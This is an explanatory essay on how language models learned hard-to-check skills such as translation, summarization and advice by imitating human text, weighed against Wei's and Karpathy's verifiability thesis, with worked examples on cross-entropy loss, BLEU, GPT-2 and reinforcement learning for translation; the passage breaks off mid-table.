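# Hard-to-verify skills that language models learned by imitating human text

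## What does the verifiability thesis say, and which skills seem to contradict it?

A language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and continues it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the early 2020s, these models became able to write fluent prose, translate, summarize, imitate a given style and offer plausible advice. They learned these skills mainly from text that people had written, at a time when no automatic procedure could reliably tell a good translation or piece of advice from a bad one.

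The verifiability thesis is the claim that developers can train an AI to do a task more easily when the results are easier to check. Researchers use it to explain why AI is much stronger in mathematics and programming than in fields like business strategy. The five skills above seem to contradict it because they are hard to check, yet language models learned them early.

### How language models learn

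Developers train a modern language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which produces a base model. The model processes a huge body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token the writer used gets a higher probability. This is called imitation training because the model learns to match what people wrote, and nobody scores the model's own writing. Jason Wei (2024) called next-word prediction "massively multi-task learning" in *Intuitions on Language Models*, because a good guess requires grammar in one sentence, arithmetic in another and a Spanish word in a third.

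Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Some of it is still imitation. Developers collect demonstrations, which are examples of a person doing the task, such as a published translation or a written reply to a question, and train the model on them. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training shifts it towards those that score higher. This requires a grader, which is any procedure, program, model or person that scores an output. A verifier is a grader that decides whether an output is correct. One example is a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. A reward model is a grader but not a verifier, because developers train it on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer, and people may well prefer a wrong answer.

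In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) dated pretraining to about 2020, training on demonstrations and human ratings to about 2022, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards to 2025. In this last method, an automatic check supplies the score. Raschka (2025) wrote in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that developers still applied verifiable rewards mainly to mathematics and code at the end of 2025.

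Reinforcement learning has trouble starting from nothing, because a model whose attempts all fail has no success to learn from. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei argues that a model should imitate until its pass rate is above zero, and that it then does better to learn from its own attempts.

### Wei's law

In July 2025 Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gave the thesis an explicit form. He starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check, whereas checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Verifier's law then states that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five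 criteria:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: a grader can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, and not only to pass or fail them.

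Wei's statement is called both "verifier's law" and "verifier's rule." His post used "law" in July 2025, and its own page still did in 2026, while the front page of his blog used "rule." Both versions give the same definition and criteria, but the front-page version adds a section on P = NP, the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. In that section, Wei extends the rule beyond computation, for example to finding the best catalyst for a chemical reaction, provided that people build systems to measure the results quickly and at scale.

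The claim that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify covers only easily checked tasks, so success at translation, which is hard to check, could not refute it. Such success could count against the proportionality claim, which covers every task and implies that AI is hard to train on tasks that are hard to check.

Wei argues that checking matters because neural networks learn most when a task meets the five criteria, since training can then take a great many small steps, each with a lot of signal. But a grader is not the only possible source of signal. Pretraining also takes an enormous number of steps, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the signal from pretraining at about 3 bits per token for most of the training period. Wei's reason may therefore be sound without showing that models learn more from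 graded tasks than from imitation.

Wei's evidence for the thesis is weaker than the reason he gives for it. He points out that most benchmarks, the field's standard tests, are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But he also says a benchmark that fails the first four criteria would struggle to become popular. If researchers seldom build tests for tasks that are hard to check, the solved benchmarks will consist of easily checked tasks, whatever else the models can do.

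### Karpathy's version and its exception

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy reached a similar position by comparing two ways of making software. Hand-written programs automate what a person can specify step by step. With neural networks, developers state an objective and training searches for a network that does well on it. What matters then is whether an AI can "practice" the task, which requires an environment that is resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can reward each attempt).

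Karpathy's conditions are looser than Wei's in that they don't require people to agree on what a good result is. One of his examples of a verifiable task is time spent watching videos, which a platform can measure even if people don't agree that more is better.

He also allows that models can become skilled at tasks that are not verifiable, but only through generalization (carrying over what they learned elsewhere) or "weaker means like imitation". People easily drop this exception when they repeat the thesis. The quotation in O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, for example, replaces it with an ellipsis. Yet it is the part that matters for prose and translation, because in it he concedes that models can learn another way and disputes only how strong that way is.

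By April 2026, Karpathy held that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, which he imagined a council of language models judging (*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, 2026). He also attributed part of the unevenness in models' abilities to what laboratories choose to train on. GPT-4 played much better chess than GPT-3.5, which Karpathy credits to the large amount of chess data in its pretraining. A program can verify who won a chess game, but on his account this gain came from more material to imitate.

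### Five skills against the criteria

Wei did not score the five skills himself. The rough scores below apply his criteria, based on the graders that existed when models first acquired the skills, and include a unit-tested program for comparison.

| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with unit tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tests cover enough cases | Partly: share of tests passed |
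| Fluent prose | Partly: errors yes, quality no | For a short passage | No | No | Partly |
| Translation | Partly: many good versions | For a sentence, by a bilingual reader | Only by word overlap | No | Partly |
| Summarization | Partly: readers differ on what matters | No: the checker must read the source | Only by word overlap | No | Partly |
| Style imitation | No | For a short passage | No | No | Partly |
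| Advice | Rarely | No: results may take years | No | No | Rarely |

These entries are judgements, and several are debatable. The low-noise column is the hardest to dispute. Wei notes that preparation can make a task easier to check, for example by writing an answer key for competition mathematics or a good set of test cases for code. A published translation is a less reliable answer key because a sentence has many good translations. Reference-based metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the overlap between an output and a human-written reference, so a good translation scores lower when it uses different words. These scores are fast and scalable but noisy.

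Human graders' ratings are also noisy. Graders can usually say which of two texts they prefer, which is why most of the skills get a "partly" for continuous reward. But Wei warned in an earlier post on evaluation that it is unclear how much graders weigh feel and style against correctness in such ratings. In an April 2026 post that Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, Karpathy called writing "much harder to explicitly judge" than code, where unit tests either pass or fail.

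Two of Wei's examples come close to skills in the table. He writes that some tasks take far longer to verify than to propose a solution for. One is writing an essay, since checking every statement in it may take longer than writing it. The other is recommending a diet. Anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that diet benefits a general population would take years. Recommending a diet is a clear case of giving advice, which, according to the law, should be among the last skills an AI learns.

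### The puzzle

If the law applied without restriction, models would learn tasks in order of how well they meet the five criteria. A program with unit tests meets nearly all of them and the five skills meet few, so models should have learned to write working software long before they could translate, summarize or advise. The actual order was closer to the reverse. Wei himself observed that language models became good at summarization and translation faster than researchers could develop good evaluations for them, "and so we stopped measuring those tasks". Chat assistants were giving fluent advice by the end of 2022. Models took longer to write software on any large scale, although tests had been available all along. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote, in another post on Willison's weblog, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

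Building software is a bigger job than summarizing an article, and the law doesn't account for difficulty, so its defenders can reasonably object that this comparison is unfair. But small tasks pose the same problem for the law. Karpathy recalls that models failed to count the letters in "strawberry". A child can count them and a one-line program can verify the answer, yet models that wrote good English got it wrong until developers patched the fault.

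The thesis also does not easily explain differences within a single skill. *Asymmetry of Verification*, a blog post by the investor Founder Collective, reports a Stanford talk in which Wei contrasted models' superhuman competition mathematics with their weak translation of rare languages. The post gives the example of Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. Verifiability may explain why models are better at mathematics than at translating Tlingit, but it explains much less about why they translate French better than Tlingit. Fewer people can check a Tlingit sentence, which matters somewhat, but there is also far less Tlingit text to imitate, and that would limit a model even if many people could check its output.

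### Early, reliable and beyond human level

Whether these skills refute the thesis depends on whether "ease of training" means how early a skill appears, how reliable it becomes, or how far it goes past human level. Helen Toner made a related distinction in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk on the unevenness of AI abilities. She asked her audience to consider the order in which capabilities arrive, the time between them, and how intensively people can exploit each one. She also treated ease of verification as one of several causes of the unevenness. Other causes included whether someone can put the context of a job into text for the model, whether an adversary is trying to make the system fail, and whether the work is physical.

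The reasons just given count against the unrestricted thesis as a prediction about when models acquire skills. It could still be right about reliability, because a skill can appear early and stay patchy for years. In April 2026 Karpathy described asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash the car. He said a state-of-the-art model may recommend walking because the car wash is so close. That answer is fluent but wrong, since the car has to be there to be washed. Karpathy contrasted this with models that could restructure a code base of 100,000 lines, work in which tests catch many of the errors. One anecdote cannot establish an error rate, but it shows how a model could learn to give advice early and still give it unreliably, which would be consistent with the thesis as a claim about reliability.

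Wei and Karpathy are most confident about performance beyond human level. Karpathy expects verifiable tasks to progress "possibly beyond the ability of top experts". Wei's leading example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions, checks them and proposes better ones. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. Nobody can demonstrate an answer better than the best one known, so a system that only copied people would have nothing further to copy, but a grader can still measure any new answer. If the thesis were restricted to learning beyond what human demonstrations already show, it would still cover this case but would no longer include the claim about timing. For translation or advice, it is hard to say what superhuman performance would look like or who could recognize it.

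## How does a model learn a skill that nobody grades?

A model can learn to write or translate without a grader because each token in human text is a target for it to predict. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicts these tokens. If the model gave a token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −ln p nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

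### The loss on one sentence

Suppose someone wrote "She poured the tea", and each word is one token. The table shows the probabilities a partly trained model might assign before and after training raises the probability of "tea" from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Token | Probability before | Loss before (nats) | Probability after | Loss after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| poured | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
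| the | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| tea | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Whole sentence | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.0003 | 8.11 |

The probability of the sentence is the product of the four token probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the token losses add up to the loss for the sentence. Cutting the loss on "tea" from 1.61 to 0.51 nats makes the sentence three times as probable. A real update changes all the probabilities at once, each by much less.

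To make these changes, training adjusts the raw token scores that the network converts into probabilities. It pushes the written token's score up with a strength of 1 minus that token's probability, which is 0.8 for "tea" in the example. It pushes every other token's score down with a strength equal to that token's probability. If "coffee" had a probability of 0.3 and "mud" had 0.001, training would push "coffee" down 300 times as hard as "mud", even though "She poured the coffee" is a good sentence.

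No step in this calculation measures whether a sentence is good, true or useful. If the writer had misspelled the last word as "tee", the same calculation would have made "tee" more probable. Comparing a prediction with the written token is arguably a form of verification, but only of which token the writer chose.

The model keeps giving "coffee" some probability because some people write it. Suppose that 60 per cent of writers end the sentence with "tea" and 40 per cent with "coffee". If the model gives "tea" a probability of q and "coffee" the rest, its average loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.6. Even then the loss is 0.67 nats, because nobody can predict which word the next writer will choose. Over a large body of text, training therefore pulls the model towards the proportions in which people write things. If most writers spell and punctuate properly, the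 model will usually do so too, but it will also learn their common mistakes.

### How ordinary text contains tasks

People translate, summarise and give advice in writing, so the text they produce contains examples of these skills. Bilingual web pages have the same passage in two languages, news sites print articles with summaries, and advice columns print letters with replies. Suppose a page gives an English sentence followed by the words "in French:". A model that could only write plausible French would have to spread its probability over a vast number of sentences. If it could also translate, it would concentrate that probability on a few, and its loss would be lower when one of them appeared. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours the ability to translate, although nobody has scored a translation.

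*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gave the first clear statement of this argument. It introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the model that, because the data was varied, next-word prediction contained "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks".

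The paper's argument starts from the idea that performing a task means producing a suitable output for an input, written p(output | input). A general system needs p(output | input, task), because the same article might call for a summary or a translation. Language can express all three in one sequence, such as the instruction "translate to French", followed by an English text and its French version. Ordinary supervised training on translation pairs would count the loss only on the French tokens, whereas pretraining counts it on every token. A model that reached the lowest possible loss on the whole sequence would therefore also have reached it on the French part.

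This reasoning doesn't show that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that sufficiently large models could learn several tasks in this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. They called the idea that it would also work on messy, real web text "speculation", and used GPT-2 to test it.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million documents, collected from links posted on Reddit that had received at least 3 "karma", a score based on other users' votes. The votes helped to select interesting pages, but nobody voted on the translations or summaries inside them. The researchers found several demonstrations of translation in this text. One was a remark that the word "perfume" is better in French, as "parfum". Another gave "As-tu aller au cinéma?" as the French for "Did you go to the movies?" The French is ungrammatical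 (it should be "Es-tu allé au cinéma?"), but the model was trained on it like the rest of the text.

### How a prompt selects a task

A base model has learned a mixture of all these activities. After a news article, a web page may continue with another paragraph, readers' comments, an advertisement or a summary. The probability of any particular continuation is a weighted average over these possibilities:

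p(continuation | text) = sum over tasks of p(task | text) × p(continuation | text, task)

A prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue, changes the first factor. If summaries follow one article in a hundred, the model will rarely produce one on its own. But internet users often write "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") before a summary, so adding those characters to the end of an article makes a summary the most likely continuation, without changing the model's parameters.

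Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2's ability to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles. With "TL;DR:" at the end of the article, its summaries had an average ROUGE score of 21.4. Without it, the score fell to 15.0. The hint clearly changed what the model was doing, but the summaries were poor. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0, and the first three sentences scored 31.6.

To test translation, the researchers gave GPT-2 a prompt that listed example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. It scored 11.5 from French into English, where it could draw on its much greater training on English, while the best system of the time that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2's result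 surprised the researchers because they had removed non-English pages from the training text. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly one five-hundredth of what earlier research on unsupervised translation had typically used.

These scores support the claim that a model can learn tasks from ordinary text, although Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's performance "still far from use-able" in practice. GPT-2 also didn't seem to be reproducing memorized pages, since its loss was similar on training pages and on pages it had never processed, and both losses fell together as the model grew. Performance on most of the tasks also improved with size, so the obvious next step was to build larger models.

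### How much signal does each method provide?

Imitation also supplies much more signal than grading. A 500-token text gives 500 targets. GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so each target carries about 15.6 bits for a model that assigns every token equal probability. This amount falls as predictions improve. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, at which rate the text would still provide 1,500 bits.

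A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt on average, however long the attempt is, and it reaches one bit only when success and failure are equally likely. For a success rate of p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the success carries 6.6 bits, but each failure carries only about 0.014 bits because failure was very likely. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt. With one success in 10,000 attempts, it falls to about 0.0015.

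Long attempts make the difference even larger. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, used about 12,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concludes that reinforcement learning with attempts this long gains less than 0.0001 bits per token generated, which is at least 30,000 times less than 3 bits per token.

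These figures measure how much information a model receives, but not how useful it is. Each digit of an unfamiliar telephone number is surprising, but learning it doesn't help a model translate. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, makes this its main objection to the bit-counting argument. If only bits per token mattered, reinforcement learning should barely work, yet it often improves a model strongly within as few as ten training steps. The essay argues that this is because pretraining provides many bits that mostly concern other things, while the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task. It supports this with a comparison that uses much the same data. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts provides a target for every token, but works less well than reinforcement learning.

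This explains well why rewards are so effective at improving a capable model, but it does less to weaken the case for imitation in skills like prose and translation, for two reasons. A reward is relevant only if the grader measures the right thing, and these skills had no reliable automatic grader. Wording is also a large part of these skills, so a greater share of the bits in a well-written page is relevant than in, say, a worked solution where only the final answer counts.

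The same essay accepts that rewards alone provide too few bits to learn a language from scratch. It says reinforcement learning can make only small, though very precise, changes to a model, which fits Wei's advice to imitate first. Older game-playing systems, which learned from rewards alone, could need millions of hours of play for simple Atari games that a person picks up in minutes.

Research from 2026 suggests that the two methods are less strictly divided than the bit counts imply. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved at different points in pretraining. Reinforcement learning was effective even on very early copies. On harder problems, though, its success depended more on the content of the pretraining text than on the model's size, so imitation still had to supply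 the starting point.

The limit of one bit per attempt also applies only to rewards given once, as a pass or fail. *RLP*, a method presented at ICLR 2026, rewards a model for written reasoning according to how much the reasoning helps predict the text that follows. This is reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from existing text and can take many values.

### Why style is easier to copy than correctness

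Even with a large supply of targets, a model learns some qualities of a text better than others. Style affects nearly every token, through word choice, sentence length, punctuation and the way a letter opens or closes, while correctness may depend on only a handful. A 500-token answer with an average loss of 3 bits per token has a total loss of 1,500 bits. If the answer contains one crucial number, and the model gives the correct number a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the total rises by 3.2 bits, or about 0.2 per cent. A model can therefore have a very low loss and still get the crucial number wrong.

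Text also rarely indicates which of its statements are false. A confident error can have the same tone and grammar as a confident truth, and telling them apart requires facts from outside the text. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Right in the Right Way*. In their bug-fixing experiment, imitation reproduced the small size of human edits but did not reliably improve correctness.

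Some of GPT-2's mistakes had the right form but the wrong content. Radford and colleagues asked it for the largest US state by land mass, and it answered "California" with a probability of 59 per cent. California is a large state, but the largest is Alaska. When they asked which state forms the western boundary of Montana, it answered "Montana". Its summaries looked like summaries, but often confused details such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt.

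Imitation can still teach facts, especially when many writers repeat them. GPT-2 correctly named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, giving that answer a probability of 83 per cent. It answered only 4.1 per cent of the test questions correctly, but its accuracy was 63.1 per cent on the one per cent of questions where it was most confident. The largest version answered 5.3 times as many correctly as the smallest. Imitation probably teaches facts because errors vary from writer to writer while the truth stays the same, so a model that predicts many writers well will tend to give the correct answer. This would not help with a misconception that most writers share, or with a question that few have written about.

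### Do a copier's errors accumulate?

During pretraining, every prediction follows text that a person wrote. When the model is in use, each prediction follows text that may include the model's own earlier mistakes. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives this mismatch as one reason to prefer training on the model's own output. If one odd sentence makes the next one worse, a model could predict single words well and still be unable to write a page.

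Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for systems that learn to act by copying an expert, using a racing game and Mario Bros. as test cases. When a system that learned to drive this way drifts slightly off course, it reaches a position the expert was never in. It has no demonstration of what to do there, so it's likely to make another mistake. They showed that, as a result, the gap between the system's performance and the expert's, called regret, can grow with the square of the length of the task.

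Suppose a copier has a 0.1 per cent chance of making its first mistake at each step, and after that mistake it gets every remaining step wrong. Over 100 steps it would make about 5 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately each time. Over 200 steps it would make about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of interaction, in which control passes gradually from the expert to the learner. Pretraining on web text can't do this, because the people who wrote the pages aren't available to show the model how to recover from its own bad sentences.

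Later work found that the quadratic growth can be avoided. The standard analysis had counted the steps at which the copier chose a different action. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead examined copying with the cross-entropy loss, which language models use. In the tea example, lowering the token losses raised the probability of the whole sentence. Training with this loss therefore fits the model to whole sequences, and the proof uses that fact.

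The proof is easiest to follow for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the copier first departs from what the expert would do, the two produce identical sequences. The chance that a departure ever happens is therefore the same whether one follows the expert and asks where the copier would have differed, or follows the copier and asks where the expert would have. Training makes that chance small on the expert's sequences, which automatically makes it small on the copier's. A departure can cost at most the entire reward, R, so the regret is at most R times the chance of a departure. Foster and colleagues arrive at this bound:

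regret ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. The result requires one of these models to represent the expert exactly. To keep the bound independent of length, the model must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and the maximum total reward must stay fixed as the task gets longer.

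Human writers do not always continue a text in the same way. When experts vary like this, the regret may shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many. The length of the text still doesn't affect how many demonstrations are needed if the reward measures the quality of the text as a whole, but if each step adds its own reward, the number needed can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the length.

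These results can apply even to a reward that nobody can measure. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) consider any measure of quality on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the coherence of a text or the correctness of a proof. The model's average quality is at least the writers' average minus the Hellinger distance, which measures how far the model's distribution of texts is from theirs. A model that matched human writing closely enough would therefore be about as good as its writers, on average, by every such measure, without a grader for any of them. Real models match it imperfectly, and as the example of the crucial number showed, a mismatch in very few tokens can greatly affect correctness.

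The experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly agreed with their theory. They trained neural networks to copy an expert network in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game Beamrider, and longer tasks did not significantly increase regret. In a car-driving task, regret rose slightly with length. The results fit the theory less well in the test closest to language, where the model had to complete a string of brackets by closing every open one in the correct order. Regret clearly grew with the length of the string. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert, and support the explanation with an indirect measure of the expert network's complexity, which rose much more for the brackets than for the car.

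For ordinary language, the most doubtful condition is that the model can represent the expert exactly, because no model of limited size can represent everything that people write online. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that errors can accumulate when this condition fails. The trained model's squared Hellinger distance from human writing may be larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to the length of the text. If the best available model's squared distance is 0.0001, then, ignoring constant factors, the trained model's could be 0.05 for a text of 500 tokens and 1 for a text of 10,000, which would make the guarantee worthless for the longer text.

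They also showed that no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this growth in the worst case. A different statistical method avoids it in principle but requires impractical computation. How much a long text drifts therefore depends on how closely the model can represent the writers it learned from. Larger models should represent them more closely and so drift less, but the bracket experiment is too artificial to show by how much.

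## How did machine translation get good without a reliable measure of quality?

Machine translation got good mainly because neural networks learned to imitate a very large number of human translations. Researchers had an automatic measure of quality, BLEU, but it was too noisy to be a good training signal. When Google used a similar score as a reward in 2016, BLEU went up, but bilingual readers did not rate the translations any higher. That experiment is valuable because it compares imitation alone with imitation plus a reward, for a skill that is hard to check.

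### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, compares a system's output with a reference, a translation of the same text by a person. The calculation starts with four fractions. The first, p₁, is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference. The others, p₂ to p₄, are the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. BLEU combines them as follows:

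BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B penalizes short outputs. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the easy words. B equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

Suppose a French newspaper writes "Le ministre a démissionné lundi après des semaines de manifestations", and the reference translation is "The minister resigned on Monday after weeks of protests". The table shows how two other translations score against this reference, ignoring capitalization.

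| Translation | Single words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday the minister stepped down following weeks of demonstrations | 6 of 10 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| The minister resigned on Monday after weeks of praise | 8 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 86 |

The first translation is accurate but scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. The second turns protests into praise but scores 86 because its other eight words match.

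BLEU is least reliable on single sentences, so researchers normally pool the counts over thousands of sentences, which evens out many chance differences in wording. Pooling doesn't help a system whose wording consistently differs from the reference translator's. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) recounts two further criticisms from 2006. Reordering the phrases of a translation may hardly change its score, and BLEU treats a harmless difference in wording the same as a mistake that changes the whole meaning. The paper also cites a 2020 analysis of a 2019 evaluation. Among the few best systems, the correlation between almost every automatic metric and human judgement fell to zero or below. BLEU could distinguish poor systems from good ones, but it was little help in improving systems that were already good.

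### Learning from paired translations

The neural systems of 2016 learned from sentences paired with human translations. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) used 36 million such pairs for English to French and 5 million for English to German. Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger. Training used the same loss as in the "She poured the tea" example, but with the original sentence as input and only the words of the translation as targets.

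Google asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 ("completely nonsense translation") to 6 ("perfect translation"). For English to Spanish, Google's older system averaged 4.89, the neural system 5.43 and human translators 5.50. For English to Chinese, the averages were 4.04, 4.59 and 4.99. Across six translation directions, the neural system closed between 58 and 87 per cent of the gap between the older system and human translators. The test was fairly easy because it used isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, 500 for each language pair. Wu and colleagues left longer and harder texts for later work.

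The older, phrase-based system translated short sequences of words and assembled them into sentences. Such systems also learned from human translations, so the improvement came from a network that could imitate those translations better, not from a better way to grade translations. Shu and colleagues note that developers of statistical systems, which include phrase-based ones, routinely tuned them on the metric later used to evaluate them. The neural system received its higher ratings in Google's production tests without any reinforcement learning.

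The neural system also made the kind of mistake one would expect of an imitator. When an English sentence said that recent events in a country had "unnerved foreign investors and locals", it wrote, in good French, that the events had attracted them. The older system translated the verb correctly.

### Google's experiment with reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues tried a grader that scored whole sentences, hoping to correct two faults of imitation training. This training rewards a network for predicting one particular translation, and it never teaches the network which of its own wrong outputs are worse than others.

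Because BLEU works badly on single sentences, they used a variant called GLEU. For sequences of one to four words, it calculates what share of the output's sequences occur in the reference and what share of the reference's occur in the output. The score is the smaller share. GLEU has the same basic weakness as BLEU. In the example above, it gives the accurate translation 0.26 and the false one 0.87, so a network that produced both would learn to prefer the false one.

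The researchers first trained the network by imitation until it stopped improving. In the second stage, the network produced 15 translations of each sentence, and training made it more likely to produce those that scored above the average of the 15. The researchers also included the imitation loss, with a small weight, to keep training stable. For English to French, imitation took six days and the second stage took about three.

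For each training method, Google then combined eight networks and asked people to rate the combined system's French translations of 500 sentences. The raters also scored translations from the best phrase-based system and the human reference translations.

| Translation | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural networks, imitation only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
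| Neural networks, imitation then reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | not given | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 points, while the human rating fell by 0.02, too small a change to be meaningful. For English to German, even BLEU did not improve on the test set, going from 24.67 to 24.60, although it rose by about 0.4 on the sentences the researchers used during development.

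Wu and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the French result: 500 sentences may be too few, the gain in BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value. The second can be roughly checked against the table. Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points should have added about 0.14 rating points, which a test of this size might miss. The experiment therefore does not prove that the reward was useless, but the researchers doubted that it improved anything except BLEU and left the extra stage out of their production experiments.

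The human ratings were noisy too. Raters gave a perfect 6 to the phrase-based translation of "She was spotted three days later by a dog walker trapped in the quarry", although Wu and colleagues point out that the French was ungrammatical and changed the meaning. A correct human translation received a 5. But raters could also recognize good translations that would get low BLEU scores. They gave a 6 to both the neural and the human version of a remark about aircraft seats, although the two versions of the quotation never shared more than three words in a row.

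### A reward that contained no information

Google's result did not show what the extra BLEU points consisted of. Choshen, Fox and colleagues examined this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), using a German-to-English system. After imitation training, the system scored 30.31 BLEU. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on BLEU raised the score to 30.73. When they repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every translation, the score reached 30.72.

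Even a constant reward can change a model. REINFORCE, the method tested, has the model draw a token at random according to its probabilities, then raises that token's score in proportion to the reward. Suppose the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6. It draws "tea" 60 per cent of the time, and each of these draws raises the score of "tea" with a strength of 0.4. Each of the other draws lowers it with a strength of 0.6. Over many draws the two effects cancel out. But training draws only a few tokens at each point in a text, and any single draw is more likely to strengthen the favourite than to weaken it, so the model tends to become more confident in what it already preferred.

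Choshen and colleagues found this sharpening in their translation system. Its average entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after training with the BLEU reward. They argue that a sharper distribution can by itself raise BLEU, but conclude only that such gains "may partially" result from factors unrelated to the reward.

Choshen and colleagues' explanation may not apply to Google's system, because Google subtracted the average score of the 15 translations from each reward. A constant reward then becomes zero and changes nothing. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a baseline that made the expected reward zero in their own system, it stopped learning. Both experiments therefore support the conclusion that a higher BLEU score after reinforcement learning is not good evidence that the model has learned from its grader to translate better.

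The same paper explains why the system had so little left to learn from the grader. The system's first choice already matched the reference in about two thirds of positions. In about half of the remaining positions, the reference token ranked fourth or lower. In simulations, REINFORCE could promote a token from second place to first, but it failed within 100,000 steps when the token started in third or fourth place. When the token started lower than fourth, its probability barely rose even after a million steps. The reward therefore helped only when imitation had already ranked the right word near the top. These experiments used small translation systems and the reinforcement learning methods of 2019, and they counted only one token as correct at each position, so they don't establish a limit on how much a reward can improve current models.

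### A better grader, and a small improvement

In 2021, Shu and colleagues used BLEURT to test whether a better grader might help. BLEURT is a neural network that compares a translation with a reference and predicts the score a person would give the translation. Its developers trained it partly on human ratings from several years of translation evaluations. It can in principle recognize that "stepped down" means "resigned", because its scores don't depend on matching words.

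Shu and colleagues started with four systems that had learned by imitation, all translating into English. Each system produced ten candidate translations of a sentence, and training made the candidate with the highest BLEURT score more probable and the one with the lowest score less probable. BLEURT scores rose by between 11 and 80 per cent. BLEU fell for three of the four languages:

| Source language | BLEU after imitation | BLEU after training with BLEURT |
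|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 |
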